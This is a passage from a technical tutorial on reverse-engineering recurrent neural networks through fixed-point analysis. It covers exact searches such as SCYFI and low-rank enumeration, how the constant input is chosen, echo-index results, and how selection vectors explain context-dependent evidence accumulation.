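| off | on | (−2, 2) | yes | attractor, both eigenvalues 0.5 |
| off | off | (2, 2) | no | virtual |

The network has exactly three fixed points, because every state has one of the four patterns. The eigenvalues come from S + WD, the recurrent Jacobian throughout the region. The calculation doesn't require a tolerance on q or a sample of starting states.

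If I − S − WD is not invertible, the region has no unique solution. The network is then at a bifurcation or has a continuous set of fixed points, such as a line attractor.

N units have 2ᴺ patterns. For 20 units this is about a million, which a computer can check one by one. For 100 units it is about 1.3 × 10³⁰, far too many to check.

### SCYFI

Eisenmann and colleagues developed SCYFI (Searcher for Cycles and Fixed Points) to avoid checking every pattern, and used it to study how networks change during training. For fixed points, it works as follows:

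1. Choose an on/off pattern at random.
2. Solve the linear equation for that pattern.
3. If the signs of the solution match the pattern and the point is new, record it.
4. If the signs do not match, take them as the next pattern and return to step 2.
5. After a set number of attempts, start again from a new random pattern.

Each discovery resets the count of random starts. The search ends when a set number of starts have produced nothing new.

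In the two-unit example, if the first guess is that both units are off, solving under that guess gives (2, 2), where both units are on. Solving again with both units on gives the saddle at (⅔, ⅔). Each restart is a full step of Newton's method. The method's linear approximation is exact within each region, so once the search has the right pattern, the only error is rounding.

The restarts can also get stuck in a loop. For example, the one-unit network h(t+1) = ½h(t) + max(h(t), 0) + 1 has no fixed point. Solving for one with the unit assumed off gives h = 2, where the unit is on, and solving with it assumed on gives h = −2, where it is off. The search therefore alternates between the two patterns until it reaches its limit on attempts.

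Eisenmann and colleagues compared the number of patterns SCYFI tries with the number an exhaustive search would need. In a network of N units, an exhaustive search that draws patterns at random without repetition needs (2ᴺ + 1)/(m + 1) draws on average to find one of m fixed points. With 20 units and one fixed point, that is about 524,000 draws. For larger networks, they built systems around a known fixed point and counted the patterns SCYFI tried before finding it. With weak weights and a stable fixed point, the count grew as log log N. With weights of typical strength, it grew roughly as N². They based the typical range on 361 trained networks, more than 95% of which fell within it. Unusually strong weights slowed the search, but it was still much faster than an exhaustive one.

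These tests measured how long it took to find one particular point, not what share of all points was found. In the weak-weight test, Eisenmann and colleagues chose search limits that let at least 50 of 75 runs find the point, so a single run could miss it. They also show that SCYFI will almost surely find every fixed point given enough random starts, because it will eventually draw every pattern. But drawing a given pattern with 99% probability takes about 4.6 × 2ᴺ starts, more than the 2ᴺ checks needed to try every pattern once.

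SCYFI is fast in practice because its restarts quickly lead to a small set of regions. In ten networks of ten units, the number of regions the searches occupied shrank exponentially with each iteration. Eisenmann and colleagues proved fast convergence only in special cases. In one, the weights are small and no weight or bias is negative. Every pattern then has a solution in the same region, so the search succeeds by the second attempt. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) describes SCYFI's computation as scaling polynomially, and often linearly, with the number of state variables, and uses the saddles SCYFI finds to trace basin boundaries.

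### Finding cycles

SCYFI can also find cycles. Minimizing q does not find them because the state keeps moving. In a k-cycle, the state returns to its starting value after k updates. SCYFI chooses a candidate pattern for each of the k steps and combines the corresponding linear updates into one. It solves for a state that the combined update leaves unchanged, computes the other states of the cycle, and checks that each state matches its candidate pattern. The eigenvalues of the product of the k Jacobians determine whether the cycle attracts nearby states.

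For example, the network h(t+1) = ½h(t) − 2 max(h(t), 0) + 1 multiplies a positive state by −1.5 and a negative one by 0.5, then adds 1. If we assume the state is positive at the first step and negative at the second, it returns to its starting value after two steps when h = 0.5(−1.5h + 1) + 1. This gives h ≈ 0.857 and a next state of about −0.286, which have the assumed signs. The product of the slopes is −0.75, so the cycle attracts. If we instead assume the state is positive at both steps, the solution is 0.4, which is the network's repelling fixed point. To avoid reporting such points as cycles, SCYFI rejects any candidate that contains a shorter cycle it has already found.

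A k-cycle has about 2ᴺᵏ possible combinations of patterns. In two-unit networks, the median number of combinations SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew only linearly with k. The stability regions it found for cycles of two and three steps matched those Eisenmann and colleagues had derived by hand. In a network fitted to the membrane voltage of a rodent cortical neuron, SCYFI found a stable 39-cycle that corresponds to the neuron's spiking. The network has 20 rectified units, so an exhaustive search for cycles of that length would have to cover about 6 × 10²³⁴ combinations.

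### Low-rank networks

In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024) proved that a complete search is feasible for many large networks if their recurrent weight matrix has low rank. A matrix of rank R can drive activity in only R independent directions. In the paper's continuous-time networks, any part of the state outside these directions decays to zero, so all the fixed points lie in an R-dimensional subspace.

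Only some of the 2ᴺ patterns occur in that subspace. Each unit switches on or off at a threshold. If R = 2, the subspace is a plane and each threshold is a straight line across it. Three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, so at least one of the eight patterns of three units never occurs. In general, N thresholds divide an R-dimensional space into at most this many regions:

C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,R)

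Here C(N,r) is the number of ways to choose r units out of N. For a fixed rank, the total grows as Nᴿ instead of 2ᴺ:

| Units | All patterns | Rank 2 | Rank 3 | Rank 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 211 | 1,351 | 21,700 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 5,051 | 166,751 | 79 million |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10³⁰¹ | 500,501 | 167 million | 8.3 × 10¹² |

Pals and colleagues list the regions by computing the points where R thresholds meet and finding the patterns around each one. They then solve R equations per region and check the signs, as before. A rank-2 network of 100 units requires solving about 10,000 systems of two equations. This method finds every fixed point, but at moderate ranks there can still be too many regions to search, even after this reduction.

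Pals and colleagues compared this method with SCYFI on a rank-2 network trained to report one of eight angles after a brief cue. The network has 17 fixed points, and SCYFI generally missed some of them when given the same number of matrix inversions as their method. In some other networks, SCYFI did not converge within the time allowed, although they note that in theory it can be faster than their method. They also combined the two by restricting SCYFI's guesses to patterns that occur in the subspace.

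Limiting the number of rectified units also makes a complete search easier. Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues analyze almost-linear networks, in which P units are rectified and the rest are linear. Such a network has 2ᴾ patterns to check, however many linear units it has, so ten rectified units give only 1,024.

### Tanh, GRU and LSTM networks

These exact methods do not work for tanh networks, because the slope of tanh changes continuously and no region has an exactly linear update. Gated networks such as the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) also multiply activities by gate values that depend on the state, so replacing every S-shaped function with straight segments would still not make the update piecewise linear. An analyst who wants a complete list of fixed points usually has to choose a piecewise-linear network before training. Replacing tanh with straight segments after training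 produces a different network, which may have gained or lost fixed points.

Exact solutions also leave out slow points. If two fixed points have just merged and vanished, the equations have no solution there, even though the network still slows down as it passes. Minimizing q can find these places in any differentiable architecture. The idea of directional fibers applies to other differentiable networks, but Katz and Reggia's step-length guarantee is specific to their tanh model.

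Low rank makes fixed points easier to find even when the units are not piecewise linear. The fixed points of a rank-2 tanh network with constant input lie in a plane, so an analyst can compute the velocity on a fine grid in that plane and draw the curves where each of the velocity's two components is zero. The fixed points are where the curves for the two components cross. A grid can still miss two crossings that are very close together, but it covers the whole region of interest instead of only the states the network visited.

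## Which input should be held constant during the search?

Even a complete list of fixed points describes a network under one constant input only. Under a different input, fixed points can move, appear or vanish. The one-unit network h(t+1) = tanh(2h(t) + u) shows how much the choice can matter. Its fixed points satisfy h = tanh(2h + u), which can be solved for the input:

u = artanh(h) − 2h

Here artanh is the inverse of tanh. The table gives the fixed points for four inputs, with the slope of the update at each point in brackets.

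| u | Lower attractor | Repelling point | Upper attractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.957 (0.17) | 0 (2.00) | 0.957 (0.17) |
| 0.25 | −0.920 (0.31) | −0.256 (1.87) | 0.976 (0.10) |
| 0.5 | −0.802 (0.71) | −0.585 (1.32) | 0.986 (0.06) |
| 0.6 | none | none | 0.989 (0.05) |

As u rises, the lower attractor and the repelling point approach each other. At u of about 0.533 they merge at −0.707, where the slope is exactly 1. For larger u, only the upper attractor remains. Sufficiently negative inputs remove the upper attractor in the same way.

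A search at u = 0 finds both memories but does not show that a weak, sustained input erases one of them. A one-step pulse must exceed 1.915 to switch the unit, but an input of 0.6 switches it if held for 12 steps.

For a small change of input, the Jacobians at a fixed point predict how far the point moves:

change in h* ≈ (I − J)⁻¹K × (change in u)

At the lower attractor of the one-unit network, J is 0.17 and K is 0.083, so the point should move by about 0.1 per unit of input. The prediction for u = 0.25 is −0.933, close to the true −0.920. For u = 0.5 it is −0.908, far from the true −0.802, because the point moves faster as it nears the merger. The formula cannot be used when J has an eigenvalue of 1, because I − J then has no inverse.

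### Zero, average, context or trial phase

Zero input is the natural choice for a network that receives brief pulses and must remember them in between. In *Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors*, Ceni, Ashwin and Livi (2018) studied such a network, a flip-flop with two memory bits. They analyzed the zero-input system and treated each pulse as a push from one attractor toward another. This produced a directed graph whose nodes are attractors and whose arrows are the switches that pulses can cause.

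Zero input is also common in work on text, although the network receives a new word at every step. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) used it to search networks that sort documents into classes in *The Geometry of Integration in Text Classification RNNs*. Their linearization adds the effect of each word through the input Jacobian. In the networks they trained on news articles, most words moved the state very little within the plane of slow points that stored the evidence, so zero is a reasonable substitute for a typical word. It is less suitable for words with a strong effect, including modifiers such as "not".

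Zero can also be an input that the network never receives. For example, the static inputs of the sine-wave generator described below were all above 0.25. A network that performs several tasks may have a rule input that indicates the current task and is always on. Searching such a network with zero input gives the fixed points of a system that training never shaped. If preprocessing subtracted the mean from the inputs, however, zero input is the average input.

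The average input is a candidate when the input fluctuates around a steady level. If u* is the average, the term K(u − u*) in the linearization averages to zero over time, so an analysis that omits this term still includes the input's steady effect. But the average can be unlike any input the network receives. If a network reads letters through one input line per letter, the average partially activates every line, which no letter does. Averaging also ignores the order of the inputs, and a later example shows that the order can decide whether a memory survives.

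An input that stays constant throughout a trial should keep that value during the search. For example, if a context signal determines which of two noisy stimuli a network must integrate, an analyst can hold the context signal at its value for the trial, set both stimuli to zero, and then repeat the search for the other context.

Many laboratory tasks consist of phases with constant input, and each phase needs its own search. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) searched each phase separately in networks that perform up to 15 tasks. They removed the input noise used in training so that the input stayed constant within each phase. The *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated datasets for testing models of neural activity, includes these tasks and attributes the success of fixed-point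 analysis on them to the constant inputs within each phase.

In one of these tasks, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay and then responds in that direction. The input is identical before the stimulus and during the delay, so both phases have the same fixed points, a central point surrounded by a ring. The state settles at different fixed points in the two phases because it starts in different places. Before the stimulus, it settles at the central point. After the stimulus, it starts farther out and settles on the ring, where its position stores the direction. A list of fixed points should therefore also record where the state starts in each phase.

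When none of these choices is clearly right, repeating the search with several inputs from real trials shows whether the conclusions depend on the choice.

### The sine-wave generator

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 200 units to turn a constant input into an oscillation. The target output for each of 51 input levels was a sine wave of a different frequency, from 0.1 to 0.6 radians per unit of time (periods from about 63 down to 10.5). The network's state circles continually and never comes near a fixed point, so it was not obvious that fixed points would explain the network.

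For each frequency, Sussillo and Barak started the search from states along the oscillation and held the input at the matching level. They found a fixed point in the middle of every oscillation. These points did not exist without their inputs. The four slowest oscillations each had a second fixed point outside the loop. Sussillo and Barak set these second points aside because the central points of the four oscillations behaved like those of the other 47.

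At each central point, 198 directions were stable and two were unstable. The unstable directions corresponded to a pair of complex eigenvalues, a ± ib, so a state near the fixed point spirals outward at a frequency of b radians per unit time. In all 51 cases, b closely matched the target frequency.

The linear system alone would spiral outward forever. In the network, tanh flattens and limits the growth, so the state settles into a loop of constant size. The eigenvalues thus account for the frequency but not the amplitude. The frequency matches closely even though the loop lies far from the point where Sussillo and Barak computed the Jacobian. To check the linear approximation at that distance, they expanded the velocity around each fixed point and compared the sizes of the linear and quadratic terms along the loop. The linear term was at least twice as large on all 51 trajectories. This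 check does not cover higher-order terms, but the close match suggests that they had little effect on the frequency.

### Interpolating between inputs

Separate searches give a list of fixed points for each input but do not show which point in one list corresponds to which point in another. Driscoll and colleagues connected the lists by changing the input gradually:

u(α) = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and searched for fixed points at each value. If a fixed point moved smoothly over the whole range of α without changing its stability, they counted it as the same point under both inputs.

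In the network that remembers a direction, a ring of fixed points was present at every step of an interpolation between the delay input and the response input. During the delay, the ring lies in dimensions that the output weights ignore, so the network holds the direction without acting on it. As the input changes, the ring rotates into dimensions that affect the output, so the same ring supports both the memory and the response.

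Another network learned both this task and a version in which it had to respond in the opposite direction. For a given stimulus, the network had two attractors with an unstable fixed point between them, under either task's rule and at every step between the two rules. Changing the rule shifted the unstable point slightly, which was enough to put the state on its other side. The state then moved to the other attractor, reversing the response.

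Tracking one fixed point is difficult when there are hundreds of others. For each value of α, Driscoll and colleagues ran the network from the start of the trial and selected the fixed point nearest to the state at the end of the phase. For two categorization tasks, they chose the nearest unstable point because it seemed more relevant to how the network separates the categories. They measured how far the selected point moved at each step and computed the largest real part of its eigenvalues.

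In a 15-task network, the selected point moved smoothly and stayed unstable throughout the interpolation between the two categorization tasks. Interpolating between a task that requires a delayed response away from the stimulus and one that requires an immediate response toward it gave a different result. Partway through, the point jumped to a distant location and the largest eigenvalue crossed 1, the border of stability in discrete time. Driscoll and colleagues interpret the jump as a bifurcation and conclude that this path gives no evidence of a shared fixed point.

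A smooth path is stronger evidence than a jump, because the selected point can also jump when the state ends up near a different fixed point, even if the old one still exists. And as Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge, a bifurcation on the straight path between two inputs does not rule out a smooth path elsewhere. In the one-unit network, raising u from −0.6 to 0.6 makes the state jump from the negative attractor to the positive one. If we first lower the self-weight from 2 to below 1, then raise u and finally restore the weight, a single fixed point moves continuously between the same two attractors. In a large network, an additional input can have an effect similar to lowering the weight, by pushing units toward the flat part of their response, which weakens their influence on one another.

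The intermediate inputs are also artificial. The network never received a blend of two rules in training, so its fixed points under a blend can help trace how the fixed points of the two real conditions are connected, but they are not evidence about ordinary trials. Driscoll and colleagues accepted points with q between 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻³. Near the top of this range, a "fixed point" may be only a slow point that remains after the true one has vanished. Even if a fixed point seems to persist from one condition to the other, q should therefore be checked at every step.

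### Inputs that keep changing

Speech and sensor readings can change at every step. An analyst can still hold the input constant at its value for each step and find the fixed point for that value. As the input changes, the fixed point moves, and the network's state follows it with a delay.

Suppose an attractor moves by a distance v per step along a mode with an eigenvalue λ between 0 and 1. Each update multiplies the state's distance from the attractor by λ, and the attractor then moves v farther away. The distance d stops changing when d = λd + v, which gives:

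d = v/(1 − λ)

For λ = 0.15, the state trails the attractor by the distance the attractor moves in about 1.2 steps, and for λ = 0.99, by the distance it moves in 100. Fast modes can therefore follow a changing input closely, but the slow modes that store information lag so far behind that the current fixed point is a poor guide to their current state.

Wernecke, Sándor and Gros (2018), in *Attractor metadynamics in terms of target points in slow–fast systems*, measured this distance in a network of three neurons whose firing thresholds drift slowly. The target point is the state where the neurons' fast variables would settle if the thresholds stopped changing. In the adiabatic regime, the average distance between state and target scaled with the drift rate, as the formula predicts. In the non-adiabatic regime, changing the drift rate had essentially no effect on the distance, and the state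 was effectively independent of its targets. The same measurement works for an external input, even though the input doesn't respond to the network's activity as the thresholds do. An analyst can slow the input down and see whether the distance shrinks in proportion.

The attractor can also vanish as it moves. If u rises slowly from 0 in the one-unit network, a state that starts at −0.957 follows the lower attractor toward −0.707. That attractor vanishes when u passes 0.533, so the state moves to the upper attractor and does not return when u is lowered back to 0.

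The theory of non-autonomous systems, whose update rule changes over time, replaces fixed points with trajectories. In *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks*, Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues (2020) look for attracting trajectories over a whole input sequence. These are sequences of states that obey the update rule and draw in nearby states. The echo index is the number of such trajectories that together attract almost every starting state. If the index is 1, the network's state eventually stops depending on where it started, while an index of 2 means the network can retain one bit of information about its starting state indefinitely.

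Ceni and colleagues proved two results that connect this count to ordinary fixed points. If every update near an attractor brings states closer to it, a small enough variation in the input turns the attractor into an attracting trajectory, so the fixed points of the constant-input system are a sound guide. But only one attracting trajectory remains when the input is strong enough to drive every unit far into the flat part of its response, however many attractors the network has without input.

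They illustrate the range between these extremes with a single unit:

h(t+1) = tanh(1.01h(t) + wu(t+1))

The input u takes random values between −1 and 1, and w sets its strength. Without input, the unit has attractors near −0.17 and 0.17. For any self-weight s above 1, an attractor disappears when a constant input exceeds a critical size:

u_c = s·h_c − artanh(h_c), where h_c = √(1 − 1/s)

For s = 2 this gives 0.533, and for s = 1.01 it gives about 0.0007. An input that always stays below the critical size cannot switch the unit, however it varies. Ceni and colleagues ran the unit from ten starting states at each of three strengths:

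| Input strength w | Attracting trajectories | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0006 | 2 | the state stays near one of the two original attractors |
| 0.01 | 1 | the state switches between the places where the attractors were |
| 0.05 | 1 | the state wanders around 0 |

Searching with zero input finds the same two attractors in all three cases. They describe a working memory only in the first case. In the second, they still explain where the state spends its time, and in the third, they explain little.

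The order of the inputs matters as well as their strength. Suppose the unit with self-weight 2 receives only +1 and −1. When the input is held constant, the unit has one fixed point, near 0.995 for +1 and near −0.995 for −1. If the input alternates at every step, the unit has two attracting trajectories, one alternating between 0.750 and 0.987 and the other between −0.750 and −0.987. The stored bit survives because neither input lasts long enough to change it. If each value lasts ten steps, the state ends each run of +1 near 0.995 and each run of −1 near −0.995, wherever it started, so the bit is lost. The average input is zero in both cases, so a search at the average input finds two attractors. This matches the unit's behavior under rapid alternation but not under the ten-step runs.

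*Transitions in echo index and dependence on input repetitions* (Ashwin and Ceni, 2023) analyzes this effect for networks that switch among a finite set of inputs. It finds that the echo index depends crucially on the minimum and maximum number of times each input repeats. It also proves that, under conditions on the attractors and their basins, the index is 1 if every input lasts long enough and at least one of them has a single attractor that draws in all states. The ten-step runs are an example.

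To estimate the echo index, an analyst can feed one recorded input sequence to the network from many starting states and count the trajectories that remain distinct. This doesn't require choosing a constant input, but it reveals much less about the mechanism because it finds no saddles and gives no eigenvalues. The echo index is also undefined when a network has a chaotic attractor. Counting trajectories is most useful as a check on a fixed-point analysis. If the analysis predicts two memories but the count under the recorded input is one, the chosen constant input was misleading.

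### The Continuous Thought Machine

A network can also change its own input. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* examines a Continuous Thought Machine with 4,096 neurons that classifies an image in 50 steps, called ticks. The image features stay the same throughout, but at each tick the network attends to different parts of the image and updates a memory of which neurons have been active together. The next state depends on this memory and the neurons' recent history as well as on the current state.

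The study freezes the image features, the memory and the history at a given tick to obtain an ordinary update rule, then applies that rule repeatedly until the state stops changing. The state converged in 3,055 of 3,072 cases, drawn from 256 images. In the other 17, it had not settled after 200 iterations, and the study found no fixed point. The median spectral radius (the size of the largest eigenvalue) was 0.15, so disturbances die out within a few ticks.

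In normal operation, the memory changes after each tick, so the fixed point moves before the state can reach it. The state's average distance was 41.4 to the current fixed point but only 5.9 to the previous tick's, so the state follows the moving point one tick behind. Under the formula for a moving attractor, the state trails the current fixed point by v/(1 − λ) and the previous one by λv/(1 − λ), so the first distance should be 1/λ times the second. For λ = 0.15, the predicted ratio is 6.7, close to the measured 7.0. The match is only rough support, because the formula assumes steady movement along a single mode.

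The state also lags behind the fixed point in the class information it carries, so the fixed point gives an early indication of where the state is heading. In a test with 50 image classes, a linear classifier identified the class with 82% accuracy from the fixed point at the first tick and 79% from the state at the same tick. One tick later, its accuracy from the state was 81%.

An untrained copy of the network also has only attracting fixed points, with a median spectral radius of 0.05. This copy is an imperfect comparison because it processed images with untrained features. The study therefore combined the trained image features with an untrained recurrent part, which gave a median of 0.24. Compared with this fairer control, training made the attraction only somewhat stronger, so the fast attraction and the resulting short delay cannot by themselves explain how the network recognizes images.

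The path of the fixed points is more informative than any one of them, because the network's answer depends on the memory accumulated over all ticks. Freezing the state after tick 4 while the memory kept accumulating cut final accuracy from 73% to 28%, and freezing it after tick 10 or 20 cut accuracy to 2–3%. A search at a single tick would find an attracting fixed point but miss the sequence of states that the answer depends on. About 77% of the fixed points' squared movement was common to all images, and the classes differed mainly by sideways shifts from this shared path. These figures come from one trained ImageNet model. Two smaller models, trained on handwritten digits and on small colour photographs, also had attracting fixed points, with median spectral radii of 0.10 and 0.068.

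## How do eigenvalues and eigenvectors reveal the computation?

The linearization around each fixed point can show which inputs the network keeps and which it discards. Suppose the input departs from its constant value u* by a small amount Δu for one step. This changes the state by KΔu, where K is the input Jacobian, and each later step multiplies the change by the recurrent Jacobian J. After k more steps, the deviation from the fixed point is JᵏKΔu.

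This product is hard to interpret directly, because J mixes the activities of all the units at every step. It becomes simpler when split into modes. The eigenvectors described so far are right eigenvectors, which satisfy Jr = λr. Each mode also has a left eigenvector ℓ, which satisfies ℓᵀJ = λℓᵀ. If the right eigenvectors are the columns of a matrix R, the left eigenvectors are the rows of R⁻¹. Because R⁻¹R is the identity matrix, a left eigenvector has a dot product of 1 with the right eigenvector of its own mode and 0 with those of all other modes. The dot product of ℓ with a deviation therefore measures how much of that mode the deviation contains. The response to the input becomes a sum over the N modes:

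JᵏKΔu = Σₐ λₐᵏ (ℓₐ·KΔu) rₐ

In each term, the dot product is how much of the input enters the mode, λₐᵏ is the share that remains after k steps, and rₐ is the activity pattern in which it appears.

In the linear approximation, the effects of successive inputs add up. Let m be the amount of the slowest mode in the state. It follows the rule:

m(t+1) = λ₁m(t) + ℓ₁·KΔu(t)

If λ₁ is 1, m is a running total of the inputs, each weighted by ℓ₁. If λ₁ is 0.99, the total loses 1% per step, and an input that adds a constant s per step can raise it to at most s/(1 − λ₁), or 100s. The left eigenvector of the slowest mode, ℓ₁, determines how much of an input the network keeps. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, call it the selection vector.

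### A two-unit example

Suppose J has the rows (1, 0.4) and (0, 0.5). Unit 2 loses half its activity at each step and passes 0.4 of it to unit 1, which keeps everything it receives. The matrix has two modes:

| Mode | Eigenvalue | Right eigenvector | Left eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0.8) |
| Fading | 0.5 | (−0.8, 1) | (0, 1) |

An input that moves the state by (0, 1) initially has no effect along the first axis. The state then goes through (0.4, 0.5), (0.6, 0.25) and (0.7, 0.125) and approaches (0.8, 0), so the input produces a lasting change of 0.8 along that axis. An input of (0.8, −1) immediately moves the state 0.8 along the first axis, but the negative activity of unit 2 gradually cancels this change. The state goes through (0.4, −0.5) and (0.2, −0.25) and returns to zero.

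Both results follow from the selection vector (1, 0.8), without a simulation. An input (a, b) leaves a lasting trace of a + 0.8b, which is 0.8 for (0, 1) and 0 for (0.8, −1). An analyst who looked only at how far each input initially pushes the state along the lasting direction would get both results wrong.

The quantity h₁ + 0.8h₂ also stays constant while the state settles, because ℓ₁ᵀJ = ℓ₁ᵀ when the eigenvalue is 1. The state therefore always returns to the first axis along a path perpendicular to the selection vector.

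To compare a network's input lines, an analyst can compute ℓ₁ᵀK, which has one entry per line. If the first line delivers (0, 1) and the second delivers (0.8, −1), the result is (0.8, 0), so the network accumulates the signal on the first line and discards the signal on the second.

### Selecting evidence by context

Mante and colleagues trained two macaque monkeys to watch moving coloured dots and report either their main direction of motion or their main colour. A cue at the start of each trial indicated which feature to report, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets. The display was of the same kind whichever feature was cued, so the monkey had to accumulate evidence about the cued feature and ignore the other.

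The recordings, 388 from single neurons and 1,014 from small groups of neurons in and around the frontal eye field, did not fit the common explanation that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the area that makes the decision. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion moved the population activity farther along the motion axis than moderate relevant motion did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choices. The second monkey's responses to motion led to the same conclusion, but its responses to colour were ambiguous.

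To look for another mechanism, Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task. The network received noisy motion and colour signals and two context inputs that indicated which signal to use. Its target output was +1 or −1 at the end of the trial. They did not specify how the network should ignore the irrelevant signal.

They searched for fixed points with the context input on and the motion and colour inputs off. In each context, the search found a row of points that approximated a line attractor, with a stable attractor for one of the two choices at each end. The two lines lay in different parts of the state space and never existed at the same time. At each point along a line, one eigenvalue was close to 0, the border of stability in continuous time, and the others had strongly negative real parts. (Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling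 of Recurrent Neural Networks*, reinterpret the line as a slow curve attached to a single stable fixed point.)

Mante and colleagues then started the network at these points and gave it one-millisecond pulses of motion or colour. A motion pulse moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the state settled back onto the line, this displacement grew in the motion context but shrank until little remained in the colour context. The linearization reproduced these paths well. Everywhere along both lines, the selection vector pointed toward the relevant input and was orthogonal to the irrelevant one.

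A small change to the two-unit example reproduces this. Let a motion pulse move the state by (0.8, 1) and a colour pulse by (0.8, −1), so that both push it equally far along the first axis. In the motion context, J is the matrix above. In the colour context, the 0.4 becomes −0.4, which turns the selection vector from (1, 0.8) to (1, −0.8):

| Context | Selection vector | Lasting effect of motion | Lasting effect of colour |
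|---|---|---|---|
| Motion | (1, 0.8) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Colour | (1, −0.8) | 0 | 1.6 |

The direction of the line, (1, 0), is the same in both contexts.

A trained network can rotate its selection vector without changing its weights. In a tanh network, J = DW, where D is a diagonal matrix of the units' slopes, 1 − h*². The context input moves the fixed points, which changes the slopes and therefore J.

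This way of selecting an input doesn't require a line attractor. Mante and colleagues trained another network only on strong signals without noise, so it had little need to accumulate evidence. It developed a saddle between the two choices instead of a line, and small differences along the slow direction grew until the state reached one of the attractors. The selection vector still determined which signal pushed the state along that direction.

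Smith and colleagues later found the same arrangement in a 128-unit network that they trained together with a switching linear model. In each context, one mode had an eigenvalue of 1, and its selection vector was nearly orthogonal to the irrelevant input.

In the recordings from the monkeys' brains, the motion and colour signals faded before the dots disappeared, while in the original network they lasted as long as the input did. Mante and colleagues suggest that the brain reduces its sensory input once it has reached a decision.

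### Changing the input or the selection vector

The lasting effect of a pulse is the dot product s·i, where s is the selection vector and i is the change of state that the pulse causes, KΔu. A network can therefore ignore a feature in one context by changing s, by changing i, or by changing both. Pagan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions*, separate these possibilities with an identity. If Δ stands for the difference between the two contexts and a bar for their average, then:

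Δ(s·i) = s̄·Δi + Δs·ī

The term Δs·ī is selection-vector modulation, the mechanism that Mante and colleagues proposed. Pagan and colleagues split s̄·Δi into direct input modulation, which is a change in the input along the line attractor, and indirect input modulation, which is a change in the input at right angles to the attractor.

In the two-unit example, each mechanism alone can reduce the lasting effect of a pulse from 1.6 to 0. In the relevant context, the pulse is (0.8, 1) and the selection vector is (1, 0.8). For each mechanism, the table shows what changes in the irrelevant context and the distance between the two contexts' positions along the line after 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps.

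| Mechanism | Pulse when irrelevant | Selection vector when irrelevant | Difference along the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct input | (−0.8, 1) | (1, 0.8) | 1.6, 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 |
| Indirect input | (0.8, −1) | (1, 0.8) | 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 |
| Selection vector | (0.8, 1) | (1, −0.8) | 0, 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 |

With direct input modulation, the response along the line differs between contexts as soon as the pulse arrives. With the other two mechanisms, the difference starts at zero and develops as the state settles. Measuring this response can therefore identify direct input modulation, but it cannot distinguish the other two mechanisms from each other.

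In an artificial network, the analyst knows the Jacobians and can compute all three terms. The result depends on which variable counts as the state. Suppose the analyst tracks x, the total input to each unit before the tanh, instead of the activity h:

| State variable | Recurrent Jacobian | Input Jacobian | Selection vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| h, after the tanh | DW | DB | s |
| x, before the tanh | WD | B | Ds |

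The lasting effect of an input is the same in both rows, since s·(DBΔu) = (Ds)·(BΔu). The slopes D, which vary with context, multiply the input in one row and the selection vector in the other. Because B is constant, the whole difference between contexts always appears in the selection vector when the analysis uses x. Pagan and colleagues point out that Mante and colleagues had used x, so their analysis could not have detected input modulation.

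Pagan and colleagues trained 1,000 networks of 100 units from different random starting weights and analyzed them in terms of h. Most still relied mainly on selection-vector modulation. They then replaced the sensory input weights to build networks with any desired mixture of the three mechanisms. This left the fixed points and selection vectors unchanged, because they had searched for fixed points with the sensory inputs off. These networks performed the task well, and their average activity resembled the recordings from monkeys and rats whichever mixture they used. The resemblance between Mante's network and the monkeys is therefore only weak evidence that the two share a mechanism.

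The rank of the weight matrix can also rule out a mechanism. If W has rank 1, then W = mnᵀ for some vectors m and n. The recurrent Jacobian is then Dmnᵀ, and the left eigenvector of its only nonzero mode points along n regardless of the slopes. Context therefore cannot rotate the network's selection vector, so the network has to change its inputs instead.

Pagan and colleagues used the timing of the response in animals. Rats heard rapid trains of short tones and, depending on the context, judged either which side most came from or whether most were high or low. From 3,495 neurons in seven rats, the researchers estimated how a single tone moved the population activity along the choice axis in each context. In some cases this effect differed between contexts immediately, and in others the difference grew gradually. The pattern varied between rats, and even between side and pitch in the same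 rat.

The mechanism should also affect behaviour. If the difference between contexts takes time to develop, a tone just before the decision should have a similar effect whether or not it is relevant, while an earlier tone should have a much larger effect when it is relevant. With direct input modulation, the difference should be equally large for early and late tones. Pagan and colleagues measured neural responses to tones in the first half of each train and how tones in the second half affected choices. As predicted, the slopes of the two measures over time were negatively correlated (r = −0.73).

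The correlation supports the model's account of how quickly the brain selects evidence, but it does not distinguish slow cases caused by a change in the direction of the selection vector s from those caused by indirect changes in the input. Distinguishing them would require estimating s.

### Counting positive and negative words

The same decomposition can explain networks that process text. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues trained networks to classify text as positive or negative, using 50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 Yelp reviews and 11,855 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They trained an LSTM, a GRU, an update-gate RNN (a simpler gated design) and a plain recurrent network on each dataset.

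They found about 500 approximate fixed points per network, spread along a curve. In the LSTM trained on Yelp, the slowest mode had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100, and the others decayed faster. The average Yelp review has about 175 words, so by its end the slowest mode retains about 84% of the effect of the first word, and the next two each retain about 17%. Only a few modes can therefore carry information from the beginning of a review to the end.

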